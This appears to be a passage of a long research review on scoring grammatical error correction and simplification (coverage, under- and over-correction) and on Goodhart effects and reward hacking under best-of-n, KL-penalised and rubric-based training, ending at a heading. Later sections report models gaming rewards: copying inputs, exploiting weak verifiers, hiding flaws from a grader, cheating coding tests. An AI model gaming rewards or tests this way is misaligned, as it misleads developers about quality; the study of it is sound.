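To estimate coverage, Choshen and Abend took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the CoNLL-2014 test essays and collected 50 corrections of each from crowd workers, who were told to correct only where necessary. For one of the sentences whose corrections varied most, "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease", no version appeared more than four times among the 50.

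A statistical method for estimating how many variants a sample has missed then gave an average of about 1,351 valid corrections per sentence. Few of them are common:

| Corrections that at least this share of editors would make | Average number per sentence | Share of all corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any | 1,351 | 100% |

The total is an extrapolation from 50 corrections per sentence, and some of the rare ones are bad. One worker wrote "may have be prone to having such diseases". In a separate check, annotators accepted even the rarest corrections 78% of the time, so mistakes like this explain only some of the rare corrections. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact total, because the common corrections make up so little of what editors write.

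Choshen and Abend next asked what score a perfect corrector would get. This imaginary system produces only valid corrections and chooses each one as often as human editors do. With two references, the number CoNLL-2014 provides, its F0.5 is only 0.42. Even with 20 references, its output would be identical to one of them only about half the time. Two real systems from 2016 scored above 0.42, although they certainly made mistakes. This is possible because the perfect corrector chooses rare corrections as often as people do, while a real system can keep to errors that nearly everyone fixes the same way. Dividing every system's score by the human score, which other researchers had suggested, would not remove that advantage.

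### Systems that changed less than people

The systems of the time changed much less than the human annotators. Choshen and Abend took the twelve competition entries from 2014 and three later systems, and counted the words each one altered, added or deleted across the test essays. In one annotator's references, 36 sentences had six changed words, but no system had more than five such sentences. The input "This is especially to people who are overseas" shows the typical difference. One annotator wrote "especially true for people" and the other "especially relevant to people". Several systems replaced "to" with "for", most left the sentence alone, and none supplied the missing adjective.

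If low coverage discourages edits, under-correction should be worst where an error has many possible fixes. The table compares the average number of edits the 2014 systems made with the number in the references.

| Error type | Systems' edits as a share of the references' edits |
|---|---|
| Singular or plural noun | 96% |
| Capital letters and spacing | 89% |
| Article or other determiner | 67% |
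| Verb tense | 29% |
| Choice of noun | 28% |
| Punctuation | 20% |
| Choice of verb | 15% |

Apart from punctuation, the error types that systems mostly left alone are those with many possible corrections. Frequency doesn't explain the split, since the more frequent types had slightly lower shares. But choosing the right verb is also harder than adding a plural ending, and a weak system would avoid hard errors under any score. Choshen and Abend grant that low coverage may not cause this pattern, but argue that the scoring would still help maintain it.

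Their most direct test varied the number of references. One of the 2016 systems produced 100 candidate corrections for each sentence, and a program chose the candidate with the highest F-score. They call this program an oracle re-ranker because it has access to the references when choosing. They ran it with different numbers of references, up to the ten available for each sentence. With more references, the chosen corrections changed more words.

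The result could have been the opposite, because extra references may also show that a phrase was acceptable as it stood. When the references allow both keeping and changing a phrase, the re-ranker keeps it. More references can therefore increase edits only where the phrase is an error and one of the 100 candidates fixes it.

Text simplification gave a similar result. Choshen and Abend estimated from 2,500 crowdsourced simplifications of 47 sentences that each sentence has about 2,636 valid simplifications on average. They re-ranked the outputs of a neural simplifier with a variant of the simplification metric SARI. The re-ranker chose an unchanged sentence 50 times with one reference and 29 times with eight.

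### Testing the causal claim

Choshen and Abend used re-ranking because no corpus with several references per sentence was large enough to retrain a system on. Re-ranking is a fair model of choosing among finished outputs, as in best-of-n selection. It is weaker evidence about training, because the re-ranker uses the references for the sentence it is correcting, whereas a trained system has to learn a general behaviour from other sentences.

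Two later studies trained on several references, with mixed results. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Focus Is What You Need For Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, took 127,986 Chinese sentences with at least three corrections each and trained the same model on one, two or three corrections per sentence.

| Corrections per training sentence | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.03 | 15.67 | 31.45 |
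| 2 | 37.50 | 18.51 | 31.11 |
| 3 | 39.22 | 16.74 | 30.92 |

Adding a second correction raised recall by almost three points, which fits the coverage argument, but adding a third removed most of that gain. In another experiment, on the full dataset, the type of correction mattered more than the number. When Ye and colleagues kept only the correction with the most edits for each sentence, the model's recall was 21.21. When they kept only the one closest to the input, recall was 16.60, but precision was ten points higher. The corrections came from volunteers on a language-learning site and varied in quality. The models learned by imitating them, not by maximising an overlap score, so these experiments test the effect of varied examples more than the incentive Choshen and Abend describe.

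*JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write extra corrections for the 38,692 BEA-2019 training and development sentences, which have one reference each, and a trained classifier to filter out invalid corrections. The training sentences then had an average of 3.9 references each. Eight systems retrained on the larger set all gained between 0.15 and 0.47 F0.5 points on M². A higher F0.5 doesn't show whether the systems now correct more of the errors they used to leave.

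Later systems also edited more despite the small number of references. Kobayashi and colleagues found that neural systems made more edits on the CoNLL-2014 essays than the 2014 entries had, and got higher M² scores. This fits the inequality, since at any level of coverage a system with a higher $p_{\text{correct}}$ has more to gain from correcting. It also suggests that much of the under-correction in 2014 came from systems that weren't good enough to attempt more.

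Choosing outputs by F0.5 with few references favours smaller edits, but the evidence that this incentive made real systems cautious is weaker. Nobody has measured how much of their caution came from the incentive and how much came from their limited ability to correct errors.

### What human rankings could not reveal

Researchers usually validate a metric by checking whether it ranks systems in the same order as human judges. Choshen and Abend point out that this check can't detect a bias towards under-correction if every system under-corrects. If a text needs 100 edits and each system makes between 10 and 20, a metric that penalises every edit after the thirtieth could still agree perfectly with the judges, because no system makes that many.

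The early rankings came from such a group and favoured caution. In data reported by Napoles and colleagues, judges ranked the unchanged essays fifth out of 13, above eight of the twelve systems. Another group of judges ranked them tenth. In both cases some systems had made the text worse, so it was reasonable to prefer precision. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) reports that, in the study with the tenth-place result, M² agreed best with the judges at $\beta = 0.18$. At that setting, a wrong edit counts about 31 times as much as a missed error. A developer who adopted it as a general rule would have built a system that hardly corrected anything.

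The results changed when researchers included text with more edits. Kobayashi and colleagues had three native speakers rank 15 versions of the essays: the unchanged text, the outputs of twelve newer systems including GPT-3.5, and two human corrections, one with minimal edits and one with sentences rewritten for fluency. The judges put the fluent human version first, GPT-3.5 second, the minimal human version fifth and the unchanged text last. The human corrections and GPT-3.5 scored comparatively low on M².

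Zhan and colleagues used the same judgements to measure how well several metrics agree with people. These are the correlations for the essays on social media, before and after adding the two most fluent versions:

| Metric | Twelve versions | With the two fluent versions |
|---|---|---|
| M² | 0.711 | −0.224 |
| ERRANT | 0.628 | −0.531 |
| GLEU | 0.886 | 0.206 |

With only fourteen points, two unusual versions can change the correlation a lot, so the exact negative values mean little. The drop itself is hard to dismiss because it also appeared in the essays on genetic testing, where M² fell from 0.806 to 0.049. Two learned metrics that need no reference stayed above 0.84 in both sets of essays. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) also found that reference-based metrics often agree less with people when fluent corrections are included.

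### Language models that edit too much

Language models have drawn the opposite complaint, that they correct too much. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, describe over-correction as changing text that is already grammatical, usually to make it more fluent, or adding irrelevant text such as an introductory remark. The problem persists in current models. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. When simply asked to fix the errors, all seven had high recall and poor precision. Telling them to make only minimal edits raised F0.5 for all but Claude Opus 4.6, where it made little difference, and lowered recall by 6 to 22 points.

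Karpo and Chernodub then used F0.5 to choose better prompts, which shows what selecting by this score does to a capable model. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed one change to the prompt at a time, with some guidance from a researcher, and kept it only if F0.5 rose on the BEA-2019 development set. The surviving prompts concentrated on precision, and most changes intended to catch more errors failed the test. The effect on the models varied:

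| Model that the prompt was tuned for | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3-Flash | 55.79 → 65.45 | 53.12 → 42.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.02 → 66.88 | 39.46 → 41.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.02 → 62.98 | 41.58 → 42.39 |

Selecting by F0.5 doesn't always make a model correct less, since only Gemini 3-Flash lost recall. The prompt tuned for Gemini made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, correct far too little, and its recall fell from 30.18 to 6.83. But with the same prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test set, close to the 78.70 of the best single fine-tuned model.

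Putting many sentences into one request also led the models to leave more of them unchanged. As the batch grew from one sentence to 120, the share left untouched rose from 33.8% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.1-Pro and from 43.8% to 80.7% for Qwen3-8B. Precision rose and recall fell. F0.5 stayed fairly flat for the three strongest models and was highest at 15 sentences, but an automatic fluency score was best with single sentences and fell almost steadily as batches grew. Karpo and Chernodub had no human evaluation, so they can't say which version readers would prefer.

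Goto and colleagues reduce over-correction by voting. They have a model correct each sentence eight times and keep only the edits that appear in enough of the eight versions. On CWEB-G, a collection of web text with few errors, this raised the F0.5 of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.9 to 36.9 but lowered recall from 61.5 to 33.1. Voting works because the obvious fix for a missing article recurs across versions, whereas stylistic changes vary. But a badly chosen verb may have several good replacements that split the vote, so voting can discard the same kinds of correction that low coverage fails to reward.

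The number of votes an edit needed depended on the references. Goto and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on development data, which for CWEB-G was eight out of eight for all three models they prompted without fine-tuning. For JFLEG, where the references are fluent rewrites, the threshold was between one and three.

### Minimal and fluent corrections

Whether a model over-corrects depends on what counts as a correction. *JFLEG* (2017) illustrates minimal and fluent correction with the sentence "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". A minimal correction is "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", which is grammatical but awkward. A fluent one is "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it." Much of the fluent version counts as wrong when scored against the minimal reference.

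Supporters of minimal edits think they suit learners, who need to see their own mistakes and keep their own meaning. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines the task as changing only what is clearly erroneous. On this view, a model that polishes a correct sentence has failed even if the result reads better. The ranking by Kobayashi and colleagues doesn't settle whether minimal edits are better for learners, because their judges were choosing good corrections, not teaching the writers. Kobayashi and colleagues also warn that a model like GPT-3.5 can produce fluent, lengthy sentences that lose the original meaning.

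Supporters of freer scoring also argue that it serves learners. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, argue that fixed references mark legitimate choices as errors and could lead schools to reject the better system. They examined 1,730 corrections by a fine-tuned GPT-4o that differed from the reference. The judges preferred the model's version in 35.61% of cases and the reference in 26.24%, and rated the two equally valid in 38.15%. Two other language models decided about two thirds of the cases and people decided the rest, so a bias towards machine-written prose may have raised GPT-4o's share. Even if the true figure is lower, many of the edits that F0.5 counts as wrong are acceptable.

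This finding doesn't justify every edit that prompted models make. Labib and colleagues judged a model that fine-tuning had already made more careful, raising its F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set from 0.46 to 0.66. They didn't judge the extra edits made by the version without fine-tuning, some of which were probably unnecessary by any standard. The fine-tuned model also still had trouble with the error types that the 2014 systems avoided. It made the reference's correction for 96.0% of spelling errors but only 48.2% of wrong verbs and 41.4% of wrong nouns. The verb and noun misses include both real failures and good corrections that the reference didn't contain.

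Some developers now set the balance between the two kinds of mistake directly. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), which trains models on Chinese, gives a reward of 2.1 for fixing a faulty sentence, 0.1 for changing it without success and −0.05 for leaving it alone. For a correct sentence, the reward is 4.0 for keeping it and −0.1 for changing it. A failed attempt to fix a faulty sentence is therefore rewarded more than leaving it alone, which removes part of the incentive in Choshen and Abend's inequality. According to *VAA-CSEC* (2026), work combining this kind of reward with GRPO markedly improved recall, although that doesn't isolate the effect of the small reward for trying.

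Competitions can also score the two standards separately. *Introducing OmniGEC* (2025) describes the MultiGEC-2025 shared task, which had separate tracks for minimal and fluent corrections, so a system built for one need not lose points under the other. Separate tracks do not solve the coverage problem, and Choshen and Abend argue that fluent references make it worse. A sentence has more valid rewrites than valid minimal corrections, so the same number of references covers a smaller share of the rewrites.

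## How optimisation makes a useful proxy misleading

A metric can agree well with human judgement on a model's ordinary outputs and still be misleading when developers use it for selection or training. Selection keeps the outputs with the highest scores, including those whose scores most overstate their quality. On tasks where the input resembles the reference, these often include unchanged copies of the input.

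### One copy in a hundred samples

An invented example shows how much harm a rare scoring error can do. Suppose a model is simplifying a sentence, and 1% of its samples are copies of the input. The other 99% are spread evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and the metric scores each of them exactly right. The copies have a quality of 0, but the metric scores them just above everything else. If samples aren't selected for high scores, this is an excellent metric, with a correlation of 0.94 between score and quality even when the copies are included.

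Best-of-n selection returns a copy whenever at least one of the n samples is a copy, which has probability $1 - 0.99^n$. Otherwise it returns the best of n real attempts, whose average quality is $n/(n+1)$. The average quality of what the reader gets is therefore

$$0.99^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Samples | Chance of returning a copy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
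| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

The average score rises throughout the table, but quality peaks at nine or ten samples. From 69 samples onwards, quality is lower than with a single random sample.

The example assumes that copies always score highest, but whether they do depends on the data. On the MSCOCO captions that Mao and Lee examined, copies scored far below trained systems and would rarely score highest. The example also assumes that every input has the same 1% chance of producing a copy. If the model instead always copied one input in a hundred and never copied the others, the copy rate would stay at 1% no matter how many samples it drew.

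The fall in quality also depends on how bad a copy is. If an untouched sentence were worth 0.5 to the reader, quality would peak at 0.88 with 14 samples and then fall back towards 0.5, about its starting value. Selection would waste computation but would not leave the reader worse off than a random sample would.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. The simplest is regressional. If a score is quality plus random error, choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality $G$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. With both averages set to zero, an output with score $m$ has an expected quality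 of

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{score} = m] = m \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is luck. With an overlap metric, some of that luck comes from the reference's wording, such as whether the annotator wrote "begin" or "start". Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error makes selecting by score less useful but not harmful.

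The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error has only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. In the invented example, the metric makes no error on 99% of samples and a large error on the rest, and the samples with large errors get the highest scores.

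Extremal Goodhart effects occur when selecting by score leads to cases where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A relationship learned in ordinary weather between its readings and storm damage would fail in a severe storm.

Causal effects arise when optimisation changes something that is correlated with quality but doesn't produce it. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example, because informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative.

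In adversarial cases, someone else with their own goals responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. The WMT entrants who optimised their translation systems for the metrics used in the ranking are a milder example.

Copying is mainly an extremal effect. Among outputs that change the input, higher overlap with the reference often means that the changes were good. At the highest scores, however, an output may overlap with the reference because it changed nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis of metrics with more than one cause fits this well, because overlap rises with both good edits and words left alone, and only the good edits are part of the goal.

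Under Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the result of training a model on the metric would also be a kind of cobra effect, because the developer gives the model an incentive and the model's response causes the extremal failure. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" more narrowly, for a model that actively manipulates the proxy. A model can learn to copy without doing this, since it only has to produce some copies and receive high rewards for them.

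*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. But copying is unusually easy to anticipate, because the copy baseline reveals the risk.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

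$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers what the developer cares about. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards cleaning two of the rooms, no switch can raise the proxy while lowering the true value. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, though it is worth less, so the pair is hackable.

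The sentence about the committee is enough to show that BLEU is hackable if the reader prefers the rewrite, because a policy that always returns the input scores higher than one that always returns the rewrite.

Skalse and colleagues then proved that almost every proxy is hackable if the set of policies includes all randomised ones. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and the useless case in which one of the two rewards is constant. A metric can be hackable even if it ranks every individual output correctly. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true quality 1, 0.6 and 0, and a metric scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. A model that always writes B has an average quality of 0.6 and an average score of 0.4. A model that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first model to the second raises the score and lowers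 the quality.

A language model is a randomised policy, so the result applies to the models in this field. Choosing among ten finished checkpoints is different, because the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that if at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, there is some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. BLEU may not be such a proxy for a particular set of ten checkpoints.

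Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the model is to find it. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular model will learn to copy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They wanted to exclude rewards that have nothing to do with the goal, since nobody would call those proxies, and to set a threshold below which true reward counts as too low. In their definition, the proxy must be correlated with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the second condition as

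$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy that maximises the proxy. In the invented example, the policy with the highest score always copies. If copies are worth 0, it does worse than the starting model, so the metric is hackable despite its 0.94 correlation. If copies are worth 0.5, it does no worse, and the metric isn't hackable in this sense. Whether copying counts as reward hacking under this definition therefore depends on how the untouched input compares with the model's usual output. For the sentence-splitting models of Aharoni and Goldberg, which invented facts, a switch to copying might have been an improvement.

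### Copying under a KL penalty

A second invented example shows what a KL penalty does to a rare copy. If training finds the best possible policy for the usual objective, in which $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, that policy has a known form. In the notation used earlier for reinforcement learning, the formula that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give is

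$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the starting model copies 1% of the time, all other outputs earn the same reward, and a copy earns 0.3 more. With BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about the gap between the unchanged committee sentence and its rewrite. After training, the probability of a copy is

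$$\frac{0.01\, e^{0.3/\beta}}{0.01\, e^{0.3/\beta} + 0.99}$$

| Penalty weight β | Advantage of a copy, $e^{0.3/\beta}$ | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% |

Halving the penalty weight β squares the advantage, so a small change in β can turn an occasional copy into the usual output. The final rate of copying also depends on the starting rate. If the model had copied only once in 10,000 samples, a β of 0.05 would raise the rate to just 4%.

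Real outputs don't all earn the same reward. If the copy scores 0.3 above the best of the other outputs, its probability is at least the value in the table. If it scores 0.3 above their average, its probability is at most that value, because good rewrites with above-average scores also become more likely.

The formula also describes an optimum that real training may never reach. A model has to sample a copy before the reward can reinforce it. With eight samples per input and an initial copy rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups contain a copy. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread, so a gap of 0.3 in BLEU may become larger or smaller in the training signal. The table's values of β therefore don't carry over directly.

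### Measured rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in experiments with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

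The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{fit}}\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the distance from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{fit}}$ are constants fitted to the data (the second has nothing to do with the penalty weight). The formula implies that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta_{\text{fit}})$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with a logarithm in it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then found that it also held with 60,000.

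Larger proxy models and more training data raised gold scores and made their decline smaller. The proxies were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons. A larger language model started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation, but it exploited the proxy about as much as the smaller one.

At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with and without the KL penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can limit how much copying a model learns but can't steer the model towards better edits.

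They attribute the decline mostly to extremal effects, since simple regressional error can't lower the gold score. Their setup left out the error that comes from the gap between what the gold model scores highly and what people want. Their proxies were also learned models, so an overlap formula may fail at a different point or in a different way.

Khalaf and colleagues later developed a theory of best-of-n selection. Under their assumptions, the average true reward either moves steadily in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows quality to improve throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then improve. Because the curve turns at most once, a developer who can measure true quality at several values of n can search for a single peak.

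They also tested a softer selection method that picks each sample $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring sample. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed the top 5%, softer selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at about 50 samples or more.

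They designed the proxy in that experiment to fail. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some of these proxies showed the same rise and fall, and softer selection reached the peak without the later decline. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to select. Choosing $\lambda$ requires true scores for a sample of outputs, so the method reduces the need for a better judge but doesn't remove it.

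### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in a newer kind of reward. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, such as facts that a good medical answer should mention. During training, a language model called the verifier checks which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is their weighted share of the total. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers afterwards.

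Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three judges rejected.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the judges' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier in much the same way.

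The rubric remained flawed even with a more accurate verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare the untrained medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

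The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. However, the researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics to test this, and they ran each setup only once. The judges are also language models, which may miss the same problems as the verifiers.

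An overlap metric has a similar gap when the reference is one of many good answers. More accurate calculation wouldn't close it, because BLEU already counts matching words exactly.

### The metric shapes the gaming

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the reward that led a model to write too many critiques had looked like the best choice beforehand. The researchers labelled 49 machine-written critiques by hand and tested several automatic ways of telling good ones from bad. Recall of the points in a human critique agreed with the labels in 46 cases, more than any other measure. The measure balancing recall with precision agreed in 42, or in 45 when it counted only the core points. These differences are small, but even a much larger test on ordinary critiques would be weak evidence of how well recall works on critiques from a model trained to maximise it.

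Copying the input offered that model no advantage, because the reward counted points from a human critique that the model couldn't see. The easiest strategy was to make many points so that some might match. After the balanced measure led to repeated critiques, the researchers instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe a task in which a model has to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible flaws in its own answer. The grader reads the list, so an honest list of flaws can lower the reward. The researchers expected the model to learn to game the reward by no longer mentioning flaws.

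The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, keeping versions that earned more reward. Across this task and two others, reward hacking generally rose and true reward fell. Deleting the instructions that described the hack raised true reward again. In the runs behind this result, the researchers had asked the second model to look for hacks, so the experiment shows that selecting prompts by a flawed score can produce reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens without such a request.

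According to Gehrmann, early rewards based on overlap led models to write disfluent text, and later metrics that compare meaning greatly reduced this problem. Copying the input would have received almost no reward in translation or image captioning, but a summariser can copy whole sentences from its input.

### Whether gaming one metric spreads

Learning to copy for a high BLEU score is fairly harmless. It would matter more if models that learned to game one metric went on to game others or to misbehave in unrelated ways. Taylor and colleagues published School of Reward Hacks, a dataset for studying this, in 2025. Each task is a short request that also reveals a flawed way of grading the answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful", where a model can either write a good note or fill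 it with those phrases.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, cite Taylor and colleagues for the risk that a model which learns to hack rewards becomes misaligned more broadly. Their own experiments indirectly support a link between different kinds of hacking. They found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B that separated reasoning about hacking a coding test from reasoning in which the model declined to. Steering the model away from hacking along directions found in coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in ordinary language tasks. If the two kinds of hacking share some internal mechanisms, training on one could plausibly strengthen the other, but Meek and colleagues didn't train a model to test this.

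Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to hack, though in the opposite direction from Taylor's question. They rewarded it in coding environments where it could cheat, then tested it on other tasks. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on new coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, but only slightly on School of Reward Hacks. The small rise may mean that hacking spread little from code to everyday writing, but the model already hacked often on those tasks before training, so it had less room to get worse.

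The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow written principles, including one against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat at coding, but even after that they continued to hack less than the original model on School of Reward Hacks.

These results are hard to apply to copying. School of Reward Hacks states the grading rule in the request, so a model that fills a note with "grateful" may be doing what the request appears to ask for. A model trained on BLEU is not shown the formula and learns only that certain outputs receive more reward. Khursheed and colleagues' coding environments are closer to BLEU training in that respect, but cheating a test is a more deliberate act than copying a sentence unchanged. A direct test would train a model on an overlap reward until it copied, then check whether it had also become more likely to game unrelated tasks.

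## Summarisers that learned to lift whole sentences

A summary must be much shorter than its input, so a summariser can't do well by returning the whole text, but it can copy parts of it. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from the input, usually whole sentences, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Instead of the copy baseline, summarisation researchers use lead-3, which returns the first three sentences of the article. It is a strong baseline for news because reporters usually put the main facts first.

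Many experiments on copying use CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 312,000 news articles. Its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that the two sites published alongside the articles.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

The simplest measure is the share of a summary's n-grams that don't occur in the article. If $G_n(T)$ is the set of different n-grams in a text $T$, the share of novel n-grams in a summary $S$ of an article $A$ is

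$$N_n = \frac{|G_n(S) \setminus G_n(A)|}{|G_n(S)|}$$

*Newsroom* introduced two further measures, coverage and density, together with a dataset of 1.3 million summaries. Both start by finding the copied fragments. As *Multi-News* (2019) explains, a program works through the summary from the first word. Whenever the next words also occur in the article, it marks the matching run as a fragment and continues after it. If $F$ is the set of fragments and $|f|$ the number of words in a fragment, then

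$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|, \qquad \text{Density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the length of the fragment that an average word belongs to, counting words outside any fragment as zero. Suppose the whole article is "The council approved the new school budget on Tuesday":

| Summary | Novel two-word runs | Coverage | Density |
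|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the new school budget on Tuesday" | 0% | 100% | 9 |
| "On Tuesday the council approved the budget" | 33% | 100% | 3 |
| "Councillors passed the school budget" | 75% | 60% | 1 |

The first two summaries have the same coverage, because every word in both comes from the article, but the lifted sentence and the rearranged one differ in density.

Comparing datasets with these measures requires care. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) notes that coverage rises as more source articles are added, since a larger source contains more of the summary's words by chance. Density depends on the raw length of the copied fragments. The peer-review summaries in *PeerSum* (2022) reuse less of their sources than those in similar datasets but have a higher density, possibly because their writers take long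 passages when they do borrow from a review.

### ROUGE as the reward

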